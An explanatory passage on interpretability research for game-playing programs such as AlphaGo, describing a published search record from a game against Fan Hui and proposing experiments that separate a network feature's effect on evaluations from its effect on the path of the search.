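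The AlphaGo paper details one search from an informal game against Fan Hui. It gives the policy network's probabilities for a single position, along with the value network's rating of each move, the averages from the tree, the visit shares and the principal variation. Fan Hui played a different move from the one AlphaGo predicted, and said after the game that the predicted move was better. The record shows where the policy, the values and the search agreed, but not what on the board led to any of the numbers.

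Studies that look inside the network have used search trees mainly as a source of examples, as in the work on AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts. No published study of chess or Go appears to trace how features inside the network affect the evaluations in the tree and, through them, the program's final choice of move.

A move's value is the average of the network's evaluations of the positions searched after it, so a program could record how much each position contributed to the difference in value between two moves. Researchers could then examine the network's activations in the positions that contributed most. Testing whether a feature found there affects the program's choice would take two experiments, because removing a feature changes both the evaluations and the path of the search. In the first, researchers would keep the original search tree and recalculate its values without the feature.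 In the second, they would run the search again from the start without the feature. If only the second experiment changed the program's move, the feature mattered mainly because it directed the search to different positions.
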